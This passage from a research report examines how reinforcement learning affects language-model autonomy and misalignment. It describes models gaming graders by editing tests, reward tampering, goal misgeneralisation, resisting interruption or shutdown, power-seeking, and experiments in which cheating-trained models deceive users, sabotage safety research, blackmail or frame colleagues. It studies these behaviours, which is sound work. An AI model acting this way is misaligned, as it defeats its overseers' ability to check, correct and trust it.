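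The timing suggests that better base models matter a great deal, but it has the same weakness as the earlier comparison, because companies were expanding reinforcement learning at the same time. Mowshowitz points out that a correlation is unsurprising when everything is improving at once. METR's horizons can't settle the question either, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the scores of some later models depend on how it treats runs in which the model cheated. A clean test would give copies of one base model different amounts of reinforcement learning and measure each copy's horizon in the same harness.

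### How ability grows with reinforcement-learning compute

The largest published study of this kind measures success at mathematics, not time horizons. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training mainly one model with 8 billion parameters. They held back 1,000 problems and tested the model on these every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each. The results followed an S-shaped curve of the same form as METR's:

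gain achieved ÷ maximum gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the reinforcement-learning compute spent so far, C_mid is the amount that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. In the study's longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the model's results over the next 50,000.

The curve implies steeply diminishing returns on a fixed set of problems. In one set of runs, B was about 2, which means that doubling compute from C_mid takes the model from 50% of the possible gain to 80%. Adding the same amount of compute after reaching ten times C_mid raises that share by less than 0.2 percentage points. The effect of a FLOP of reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on when in the run it comes.

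Khatri and colleagues also raised the estimated maximum share of problems solved from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, which takes very little compute. Letting the model write longer answers slowed early progress but raised the maximum. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, so the effect of the same training depended heavily on the base model.

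*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* examines this dependence more systematically, using chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The models were pretrained on human games, fine-tuned on examples of reasoning about positions, and then trained by reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward only for finding every move of the solution. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, a model's prediction error after pretraining was a good guide to its later success on puzzles. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

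For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share of compute to devote to reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the compute budget grew. While the base model is weak, extra compute is better used on pretraining. Once it is stronger, devoting more to reinforcement learning becomes worthwhile.

There is much less evidence about the largest models. Ord's estimate of poor returns from reinforcement-learning compute rests mainly on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, as Epoch AI explains. On a mathematics competition, the score rose from about 20% to 80% as inference compute increased a hundredfold, and from about 33% to 66% as reinforcement-learning compute increased a hundredfold. Ord takes the second slope as half the first, so matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. The percentages above give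 about 4,000 times instead, so the estimate is sensitive to small differences in reading the charts. Ord checked it against o3 and GPT-5 and found it broadly consistent.

Epoch AI accepts that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve. It objects that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better training methods can change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' improved method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as a common older one. OpenAI also had little reason to economise when reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs. Most relevant to autonomy, Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of inference, such as many of METR's. Epoch AI gives no measurements for this claim, but if the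 claim is right, a slope measured on a mathematics competition will miss much of what reinforcement learning adds.

The smooth curves may not apply to agents. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted similar curves to two reinforcement-learning runs and then trained for almost twice as long. The curves predicted results well in mathematics, the main training subject, but less well in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues list multi-turn agentic tasks as future work.

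### Why small gains in reliability lengthen the horizon

Small chances of failure compound over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. A model that is 99% reliable per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that is 99.9% reliable has an even chance of completing 693. Training could therefore extend a model's time horizon tenfold just by making it more reliable at steps it can already do.

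Actual models do worse than this arithmetic predicts. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) chained school mathematics problems so that each answer became an input to the next. Its 3-billion-parameter model solved 83% of single problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved 69% of two-problem chains and 57% of three-problem chains, but it solved 35% and 20%. The paper attributes the gap to skills that only chains require, such as keeping track of intermediate values.

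They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on chains of one problem, then two, and so on up to five, rewarding only the final answer. For each chain length tested, the table gives the success rate before this training and after the training had reached chains of that length.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | After training up to that length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.1% | 56.2% |
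| 3 | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 9.8% |

The order of training was essential. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems raised success on two-problem chains only to 39%. Training on five-problem chains from the start didn't help with long chains, because the model produced almost no correct answers to learn from. Training on chains of up to three problems raised success on four-problem chains from 6.7% to 15.6%, which gave the next stage more correct answers to learn from.

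Of the studies of small models, this one comes closest to testing whether reinforcement learning lengthens horizons. It found that it does, with success rates on the longest chains rising by a factor of two to three. But five linked sums are a much smaller task than an hour of programming. Every problem in the chain is also stated in advance, so the model never has to decide what to do next, which is a large part of autonomy.

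### Creating abilities or drawing them out

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use more reliably those it already had. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability p per attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% but reduces the second to zero. On a single attempt at each problem, the trained model looks much better, averaging 45% against the base model's 20.5%. But with 1,000 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only the first.

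In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k and the base models at large k. The base models could also already produce the trained models' successful reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what its trained version can do, but they found that distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, could add new patterns of reasoning.

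ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion after much longer training. According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. Motwani and colleagues likewise report that their model kept its advantage over the alternatives at up to 128 attempts. On this view, the models that Yue and colleagues tested had been trained too briefly, or on problems too similar to what the models already knew.

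Experiments in 2026 found both effects. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per test problem. Training usually raised the success rate on one attempt but lowered it within 1,024 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a planning task where the Qwen base model rarely succeeded, training raised both rates, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming test.

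They also compared the strategies in the answers. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear among the base model's answers to the same question. That percentage may overstate new abilities, because the comparison had only 16 base-model answers per question. A strategy that the base model uses in 5% of its attempts has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues prove mathematically that reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves within a fixed number of attempts just by making rare strategies more common.

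*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that the effect of reinforcement learning on chess models depended on puzzle difficulty. On easy puzzles, it made the models more likely to choose correct moves they already favored. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led them to choose correct moves they had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong moves. This would explain why success on the first attempt rose steadily while success within 16 attempts barely changed in the larger models.

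Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that how much reinforcement learning adds depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning amplifies them. If it has every component skill but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to do so, provided it succeeds often enough to earn some rewards. If it lacks the component skills, it needs other training first. In experiments with three small models, Qu found that some that could perform every component reliably still learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. They improved substantially after a modest amount of supervised training on combinations.

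Long agentic tasks probably often fall into the middle case. A model may be able to read a log, edit a file and run a test, yet rarely complete forty such steps in the right order. Whether teaching it to do so adds a new ability depends partly on the definition of "new ability", but the model would still have learned something.

Pachocki's account of how reasoning models came about describes elicitation. In OpenAI's essay, he writes that GPT-4 could already make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, which led the company to train for it deliberately. His account fits the two series, since autonomy could have grown as OpenAI learned to elicit it from a base model of roughly constant quality. But the two series fit Qu's middle case equally well, because log-perplexity doesn't measure whether a model can combine its skills over a long task.

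### The information in a rollout

Part of the argument for elicitation is based on the maximum amount a model could learn from each kind of training. In pretraining, the model learns from predicting every token, and Ord estimates in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that this provides about 3 bits of new information per token for most of the process. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.) In outcome-based reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, a whole rollout provides at most one bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a rollout of 10,000 tokens, and a hundredth of that for a rollout of a million.

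Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, adds that most rollouts carry less than one bit. If a model succeeds with probability p, the information in a pass-or-fail result is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This equals one bit when p is 50% and only 0.08 bits when p is 1%. If the model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, a result carries less than 0.0002 bits on average, because failure was almost certain. Being told the correct answer would carry nearly 17 bits. Reinforcement learning is therefore very inefficient until a model is already fairly good at the task. For this reason, Patel is not surprised that it mostly seems to draw out existing abilities.

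DeepSeek's R1-Zero received little information from reinforcement learning. Its roughly 5.3 million rollouts provided at most about 5.3 million bits of pass-or-fail information, or 0.7 megabytes. Ord estimates that pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens provided about 5.5 terabytes, about eight million times as much. Yet the small amount from reinforcement learning was enough to turn a model that continues text into one that works through hard problems at length.

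The comparison sets an upper limit on learning, and Ord stresses that a higher limit doesn't guarantee that a model learns more. Much of what pretraining teaches is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hurried forum comment, whereas success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to it. Developers can also give the model more information per rollout by scoring partial success. Dwarkesh Patel similarly concedes that reinforcement learning can teach a model to notice and correct mistakes in ways that suit its particular strengths. Text on the web seldom records how people do this, and even more rarely how a model should.

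*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al., 2025) reported that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters and left the rest almost unchanged. This also fits the idea that reinforcement learning adjusts a model rather than rebuilding it. But the number of changed parameters is a poor measure of the change in behaviour. A small adjustment to how readily a model gives up could lengthen its time horizon more than a large addition to its knowledge of history.

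Ord draws a different conclusion from the scarcity of information. He suspects that reinforcement learning greatly improves models at the tasks it covers but helps little with others, so later models will have fewer of the unexpected abilities that appeared in GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, reinforcement learning would add the most autonomy in fields like programming, where companies have concentrated their training. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in their smaller models, where reinforcement learning on mathematics consistently improved mathematics but had varied and sometimes harmful effects on other subjects.

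### What elicitation means for risk and for counting compute

A base model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts isn't autonomous in any practical sense. In mathematics, someone can let it try 1,000 times and keep the correct answer. An agent working on live computer systems usually can't retry like this, because a failed attempt may do something irreversible, such as deleting a database or alerting an administrator. Success on the first attempt therefore matters more for judging risk than success within 1,024 attempts, and reinforcement learning improves first-attempt success much more consistently.

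This weakens the argument that elicitation is harmless, but elicitation still gives regulators a reason to count pretraining. If pretraining determines what later training can draw out, pretraining compute indicates how capable a model could become, including after other developers train it further. One company may release an open-weight model after little reinforcement learning, and another may add much more, as Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Drawing out capabilities takes less extra compute when the base model is better, as the larger model in Khatri and colleagues' experiments showed. If regulators discounted pretraining, they would give too little attention to models that could reach a much longer horizon with one more training run.

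If reinforcement learning instead creates abilities, its compute is a more important warning sign. The evidence that it does is clearest for combinations of skills that a base model rarely or never manages unaided, which long tasks also require. But none of the experiments gives a fixed rate for converting reinforcement-learning FLOP into equivalent pretraining FLOP. The added ability depended on the base model, the choice and order of tasks, the training method, and how far the run had already gone. For the largest models, the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5 remains the best public evidence that post-training can greatly extend autonomy, but it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from those of supervised data, longer context, better harnesses and more inference.

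## Why rewarding outcomes on long tasks could produce misaligned behaviour

A model that can work alone for hours will cause loss of control through its own conduct only if it also tends to act against instructions or evade oversight. The main theoretical reason to expect this tendency from outcome-based reinforcement learning is that it rewards results regardless of how the model gets them. This basic argument needs only a few assumptions, but stronger versions, in which the model acquires harmful goals or seeks power, need more, and researchers dispute them.

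### How a shortcut spreads

Suppose that of 16 rollouts on the pytest task, four repair the fault, four alter the test so that it passes, and eight fail. If the grader checks only whether the tests pass, the average reward is 0.5 and all eight passing rollouts have the same advantage, +0.5. The training program then applies the same rule to make both repairing the code and altering the test more likely.

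The two strategies don't stay level, because altering a test is easier than repairing a program. In a simple model of selection, each update changes the odds of the shortcut against honest work as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(η × (s − h))

Here s is the shortcut's success rate, h is the success rate of honest work, and η sets the size of each update. If the shortcut succeeds 90% of the time, honest work succeeds 20% of the time and η is 0.1, the odds of the model taking the shortcut rather than working honestly grow by a factor of exp(0.1 × 0.7), or about 7%, per update. A shortcut that starts at odds of 1 to 19 becomes as likely as honest work after about 42 updates.

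| Updates | Rollouts that use the shortcut | Rollouts that earn the reward | Rollouts that honestly solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 23.5% | 19% |
| 42 | 50% | 55% | 10% |
| 84 | 95% | 86.5% | 1% |

A developer who watched only the reward would think this run a great success.

These numbers are illustrative. Real models have many overlapping strategies, and a rare one spreads more slowly than the formula implies because few rollouts contain it. At the start of this example, 44% of groups of 16 rollouts would include no shortcut. But training still favours the shortcut as long as it earns more reward than honest work.

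Real graders leave such openings. Patel and AJ write that heavy use of unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, leads models to focus on passing tests instead of writing good code, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet would edit the test file. They also describe a robot arm meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to turn the block upside down. Human judges can make similar mistakes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a claw that people trained to grasp a ball. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping to the people scoring it.

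A better grader can reverse the selection. If it catches a fraction d of the shortcuts and gives them no reward, honest work earns more reward on average once d exceeds 1 − h ÷ s. In the example, the grader has to catch 78% of shortcuts. On a harder task, where honest work succeeds only 2% of the time, it has to catch 98%. Deducting a point for every shortcut caught would lower these requirements to 39% and 49%, so penalties help a lot when the grader can recognise shortcuts.

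Penalties discourage only the shortcuts the grader catches, so the others can become more common. Ngo and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as models gain "situational awareness", the ability to use knowledge about themselves and their circumstances, including how people are likely to check their work. Such a model could behave well wherever a check is likely and take shortcuts elsewhere. Its supervisors would then struggle to tell whether penalties had improved its behaviour or only made its misbehaviour subtler.

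### Why longer tasks make the problem worse

If each step of a task has a 1% chance of presenting a shortcut, a 10-step rollout has a 10% chance of presenting at least one, and a 500-step rollout has a 99% chance. A model that takes only one in a hundred of the shortcuts it meets would still use one in 0.1% of the short rollouts and 4.9% of the long ones. The 4.9% figure is close to the starting odds in the example above.

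Honest work also becomes less likely to succeed as tasks get longer. A model that performs each step correctly 99.7% of the time completes 97% of 10-step tasks but only 22% of 500-step tasks. A shortcut that works 90% of the time would succeed less often than honest work on the 10-step tasks but far more often on the 500-step tasks. These figures assume that steps are independent, and Motwani and colleagues' results suggest that honest success falls even faster.

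Long rollouts also make it harder to work out which actions led to the outcome, a problem known as temporal credit assignment. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *From Outcomes to Actions* that training with Group Relative Policy Optimization is stable on short interactions but becomes unstable on longer ones, often with a sudden collapse in reward. Their concern is performance, but giving every action the same credit could also reinforce needless risks. If an agent gives itself wider access to a computer and then repairs a program without using that access, rewarding the repair still makes the agent more likely to widen its access again.

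To address this, Jiang and colleagues compare the actions the model usually takes with those in rollouts that eventually succeed, and give more credit to actions typical of the successful rollouts. This should help an agent learn to search in the right place. It wouldn't help with a faulty grader, since altering the test is also typical of rollouts that the grader passes. More precise credit could even make the model learn that shortcut faster.

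### Rewarding steps or approved plans

A process reward scores the steps of a rollout instead of, or in addition to, its result. On the pytest task, a second model could check each command and reject any that changed a test. Cheating would then no longer increase the reward, provided that the second model detected it.

Judging every step of a long task has drawbacks, partly because the judge makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, about 99% of honest 500-step rollouts will contain at least one wrong rejection. A developer who cancelled the reward after any rejection would leave the model almost nothing to learn from. Smaller deductions would avoid this, but would make successful shortcuts more likely to be rewarded overall. Judging 500 steps also usually takes more computation than checking one result.

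Another approach is to reward a plan or action for how good it looks to an overseer beforehand, with no further reward if it later succeeds. An agent then gains nothing from a scheme that benefits it only at the end, unless the overseer would approve each part. But the developer gives up the main attraction of outcome rewards, that the model can discover methods nobody thought of. If the overseer undervalues an unfamiliar but excellent move, training will discourage it. Performance should therefore suffer most on tasks at the limit of the overseer's understanding, which are often the tasks developers most want models to learn. An overseer can also approve a bad plan because it sounds convincing, as the people watching the claw approved a grasp that never happened.

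### From a shortcut to a goal

A model that alters tests in a coding exercise has learned a bad habit. This is a reason to worry about loss of control only if we expect the habit to carry over to other situations, or expect training to produce a more general tendency to misbehave.

Ngo and colleagues say that a model plans towards a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured outcome. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. They cite an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. During training, there were more boxes than keys. When the researchers provided more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys long after it had enough. The reward had been correct throughout, but the agent had always had to collect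 keys to earn it.

Ngo and colleagues expect models to learn whichever goals accompany reward most consistently. If graders make the same mistake across many tasks, a model could learn to be convincing instead of truthful. If many tasks require money, computing power or access, it could learn to acquire these for their own sake. Training on a wider range of tasks would remove many of these accidental correlations between goals and reward, though some could remain.

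Task length matters because a goal learned on long projects may apply over long periods. Ngo and colleagues also think that goals can extend beyond the tasks on which a model learned them. For example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human feedback, to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. That example is harmless, and it shows that generalisation can spread good behaviour as well as bad.

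Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how goals form in a much simpler setting. They trained 108 small agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, including many it had never seen together. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and a simple ranking of the objects predicted about 90% of choices in pairs that were not used to build the ranking. Shape usually mattered more than colour, although the reward did not favour either. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, and could prevent the agent from forming new ones.

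If language models behave similarly, the order of training matters. What a model learns in pretraining could persist through later training on outcome rewards, but bad behaviour learned in an early reinforcement-learning stage could also persist through later safety training. Experiments on maze agents that start with no knowledge are weak evidence for either conclusion.

Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that pretraining makes crude misgeneralisation much less likely. A language model is trained on text about nearly every area of human life and can explain why an agent shouldn't hoard keys and ignore the boxes they open. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral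 reasons. He adds that the known cases of misgeneralisation are far milder than a catastrophe would require, and that many involve very simple systems.

Ngo and colleagues reply that understanding what people want doesn't make a model adopt it as a goal, because training selects for whatever scores well. GPT-4o's answer in a conversation is also limited evidence about how a model will act 400 steps into a task after heavy training on outcomes. Even so, pretraining probably matters a great deal, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. In the selection model, a shortcut that appears in one rollout in 2,000 reaches parity after 109 updates, and at Xiaomi's rate of 25,000 rollouts per step it would appear about 12 times each step. At that rate, behaviour that appears once in ten million rollouts would probably not occur in the first 100 steps. Pretraining therefore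 protects much better against bizarre and terrible acts than against ordinary corner-cutting, which is common in the text people write and easy to find by accident.

### Whether a model would pursue reward itself

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to work out what its rewards are for. The agent might conclude that people are pleased when it completes its task, or that the reward signal itself is the goal. Nothing it observes could disprove the second conclusion, because the signal accompanies every success. An agent that reached that conclusion would have reason to seize control of the signal. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete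 people for resources such as energy, and Cohen asks whether laws could prevent its deployment.

One objection to this conclusion is that the trained model need not aim for reward. The training program uses the reward to change the weights, and the model may never receive it as information. If a developer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that led it to do so, which are mostly about rubbish and bins. Selecting for a result doesn't have to produce a desire for it. For example, evolution selected people for having descendants, yet many people choose to have none. Some learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs usually assume that the agent tries every action often enough, which no agent could do in the real world.

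The objection refutes the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition. It is less convincing as a prediction about language models, because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. A model's reasoning may already include predictions of what the grader will accept, and if that reasoning leads to a high score, training will reinforce it.

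A model that alters a test may be pursuing the score, or it may have learned an unintended way to finish the task. Offering it a choice between finishing the task without reward and receiving the reward without finishing would better distinguish these explanations. The difference matters for oversight because a reward-seeking model would have a reason to tamper with the grading system itself, while a model aiming only to finish the task would break the rules that kept it from finishing.

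Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including imitation learning and "myopia", in which an agent considers only near-term reward, but they have concerns about each.

### Power as a means to other ends

An agent can seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Instrumental goals help an agent achieve other goals, and some, such as staying switched on and having resources, help with very many. Ngo and colleagues use the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if someone has destroyed it. They add that survival is useful to this robot only until it delivers the coffee. An agent with a month-long project has reason to preserve itself for much longer.

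Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into a theorem. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can obtain starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ sets how much later rewards count. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent trapped in one state can expect an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3, because having more options gives it a better chance of finding a high reward.

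Suppose an agent maximises its long-run average reward and can settle in any of 100 states, each with a different reward. One of these states is shutdown, which the agent can't leave. Across all the ways of assigning the rewards to the states, shutdown has the highest reward in only 1%. In the other 99%, the best policy avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result and conjecture that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

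The theorem covers only agents that follow the best possible policy in a world with finitely many states, and the paper that proves it acknowledges that trained systems are rarely optimal in complex environments. Developers also do not choose reward functions at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many kinds of suboptimal decision-making, provided that changing a parameter can redirect them towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained systems only insofar as they optimise the reward function used in training. The dispute about reward as a goal leaves open whether they do.

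Thorstad imagines an agent that, instead of having one shutdown state, could enter a large network of harmless states in which it counted sheep forever. If the network had enough states, the theorem would imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Either adding such a network would be an easy solution to the danger, or a sensible agent would treat all these states as much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour. Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do under rearranged values is little evidence of what it will do, unless training could easily have produced those values.

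He also distinguishes finding power useful from pursuing it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent could likewise value staying switched on and still stop when told to. These objections seriously weaken any argument from the theorems to an AI takeover. They do much less to rule out smaller failures of control, such as an agent ignoring a command to stop because it has nearly finished its task.

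Training could produce those smaller failures without any general tendency to seek power. If an interruption ends a rollout before the task is complete, the agent receives no reward, but an agent that gets around the interruption may still receive the full reward. Selection would then favour evasion, just as it favours altering tests. If the training tasks contain no interruptions, training doesn't directly reward resisting them, and any resistance has to come from generalisation. Developers could also select for compliance by including stop commands in training and rewarding the agent for obeying them.

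### What the theory predicts, and why FLOP is a poor guide

Developers can test the selection argument. If it is right, shortcuts should become more common during training when they earn more reward than honest work, and less common when a better grader removes that advantage, even if the two training runs use the same compute. The problem should be worst on long, hard tasks, where honest success is rare. Reward should also rise faster than the quality of the work, as measured by an independent check.

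The stronger theories require different evidence. Goal misgeneralisation predicts that a trained model will competently pursue the wrong outcome in situations unlike its training. The instrumental argument predicts that models will protect their access or avoid interruption when doing so helps them finish a task, and that they will do this more often on long tasks. If a model cheated only on the tasks where cheating was rewarded in training, that would support the selection argument but neither of these theories.

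Whether more reinforcement-learning compute makes shortcuts more or less common depends on how well the grader catches them. For example, two runs might use the same number of FLOP, start with shortcuts in 5% of rollouts, and have the success rates above. If the grader catches no shortcuts in the first run and 90% of them in the second, then after 100 updates shortcuts make up 98% of rollouts in the first run and 1.7% in the second. Doubling the compute raises the first figure to nearly 100% and lowers the second to 0.6%.

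Compute would still correlate with risk to some extent, because longer tasks use more of it. A 500-step rollout takes at least 50 times as much compute as a 10-step one if the steps are equally long. But a developer could use as much compute training on a very large number of short mathematics problems with hard-to-fake answers as on long tasks. To tell these training runs apart, a regulator would have to know how long the tasks were, how often honest attempts succeeded, and how many of the shortcuts the grader missed.

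## Testing whether reinforcement learning causes misalignment

Experiments show that rewarding a language model for cheating on programming tasks can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. The effect varies greatly between models, and adding one line to the training prompt can largely prevent it. Supervised fine-tuning can also produce the effect. Nobody appears to have measured how misalignment changes as reinforcement-learning compute grows from small amounts to large.

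### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with several copies of one model. Researchers train each copy with the same amount of compute and vary only one thing between them, such as the reward or the kind of training. They measure behaviour before, during and after training, since a finished model's bad behaviour may have been there before training. They also test the copies on tasks unlike those used in training, to see whether training changed more than the behaviour it rewarded.

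Each version of the training needs several runs because the results depend heavily on chance. A model may find a shortcut at the fifth step in one run and never find it in another.

The conclusion depends on what the researchers change between copies of a model. If they give one copy a grader it can fool and another a sound grader, they test the effect of a bad reward. To show that reinforcement learning is riskier than other training, they would have to compare it with, say, supervised fine-tuning at equal compute. To show that more reinforcement learning brings more misalignment, they would have to train copies for different lengths of time. The best-controlled experiments on language models so far change the grader.

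### How cheating on code spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes the best-known experiment. Researchers at Anthropic first told a model about several ways to cheat, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where those cheats would earn the reward. The model learned to cheat, as the selection argument predicts, but it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research, as Jose and Stastny (2026) explain in *Shallow Beliefs*. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

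This experiment is more realistic than most because it used Anthropic's own training tasks. Its main weakness, as Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) point out in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, is that Anthropic used a closed model and gave few details of the training. Other researchers therefore couldn't tell how far the result depended on Anthropic's model and methods.

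Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 programming problems and deliberately made the tests wrong, so that a correct program would fail and a model had to cheat to earn the reward. The prompt described the possible cheats. Training lasted only 24 steps, with four problems in each. Other copies of the model trained on a version of the tasks without the loopholes. They ran each version of the training five times.

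The researchers measured misalignment by having an AI auditor put each model through 101 simulated situations and an AI judge score the transcripts for eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user. Two further scenarios gave the model a chance to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. None of these situations resembled the coding problems. The models that learned to cheat were cheating on nearly every problem by the end of training, and their misalignment scores rose as the cheating began. The scores didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

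This comes close to a fair test, because the copies started from the same model, trained for the same number of steps and differed in whether cheating was rewarded. But if the patched tasks kept their wrong tests, almost no attempt could earn a reward, and the control models would hardly have changed during training. The two groups would then have trained for the same number of steps but learned different amounts. The starting model had also been through Meta's post-training, so the experiment shows what a little more reinforcement learning can do to a finished chat model, not what the whole stage does to a base model.

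In further experiments in 2026, the open-weight models Olmo 3, GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 also learned to cheat, but this did not always lead to broader misbehaviour. Olmo 3 misbehaved elsewhere on some tests and in some runs but not in others. Kimi K2.5, which nobody had told about the cheats in advance, showed almost no broader misbehaviour. A model may be more likely to generalise from its behaviour if it has read a description of that behaviour as cheating, but this is only a guess. Researchers also tend not to publish experiments that fail to find an effect, so the published results may make cheating appear to lead to broader misbehaviour more reliably than it does.

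### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

If a model has learned from its pretraining text that cheaters tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, rewarding it for cheating may also strengthen those other traits. Researchers can test this explanation by changing what cheating implies about the model's character while keeping the reward the same.

Inoculation prompting adds a line to the training prompt that presents the unwanted behaviour as acceptable. In one version, Jose and Stastny told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found that inoculation prompting, stopping the cheating itself, and giving the model more varied safety training each prevented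 cheating from leading to broader misalignment.

The inoculated models were trained with the same algorithm, tasks and number of steps as the others, and they ended up cheating just as much. One line of text accounted for most of the difference in how the two groups behaved outside those tasks. A measure of reinforcement-learning FLOP would miss this difference because it would give both groups the same value.

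Inoculation prompting doesn't stop the cheating, and Jose and Stastny warn that it can speed the cheating up. They also note that another replication, with different models, found no measurable benefit. Developers can only use the method on behaviour they expect, and they have to apply it during training.

Jose and Stastny therefore tried to inoculate the model beforehand. They generated about 56,000 documents, such as invented magazine articles, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. After training on these documents, the model spoke well of reward hacking even when questioners argued against it. But when it then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the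 documents. By chance alone, the four highest of nine scores would all fall in the group of four only once in 126 times, or less than 1% of the time.

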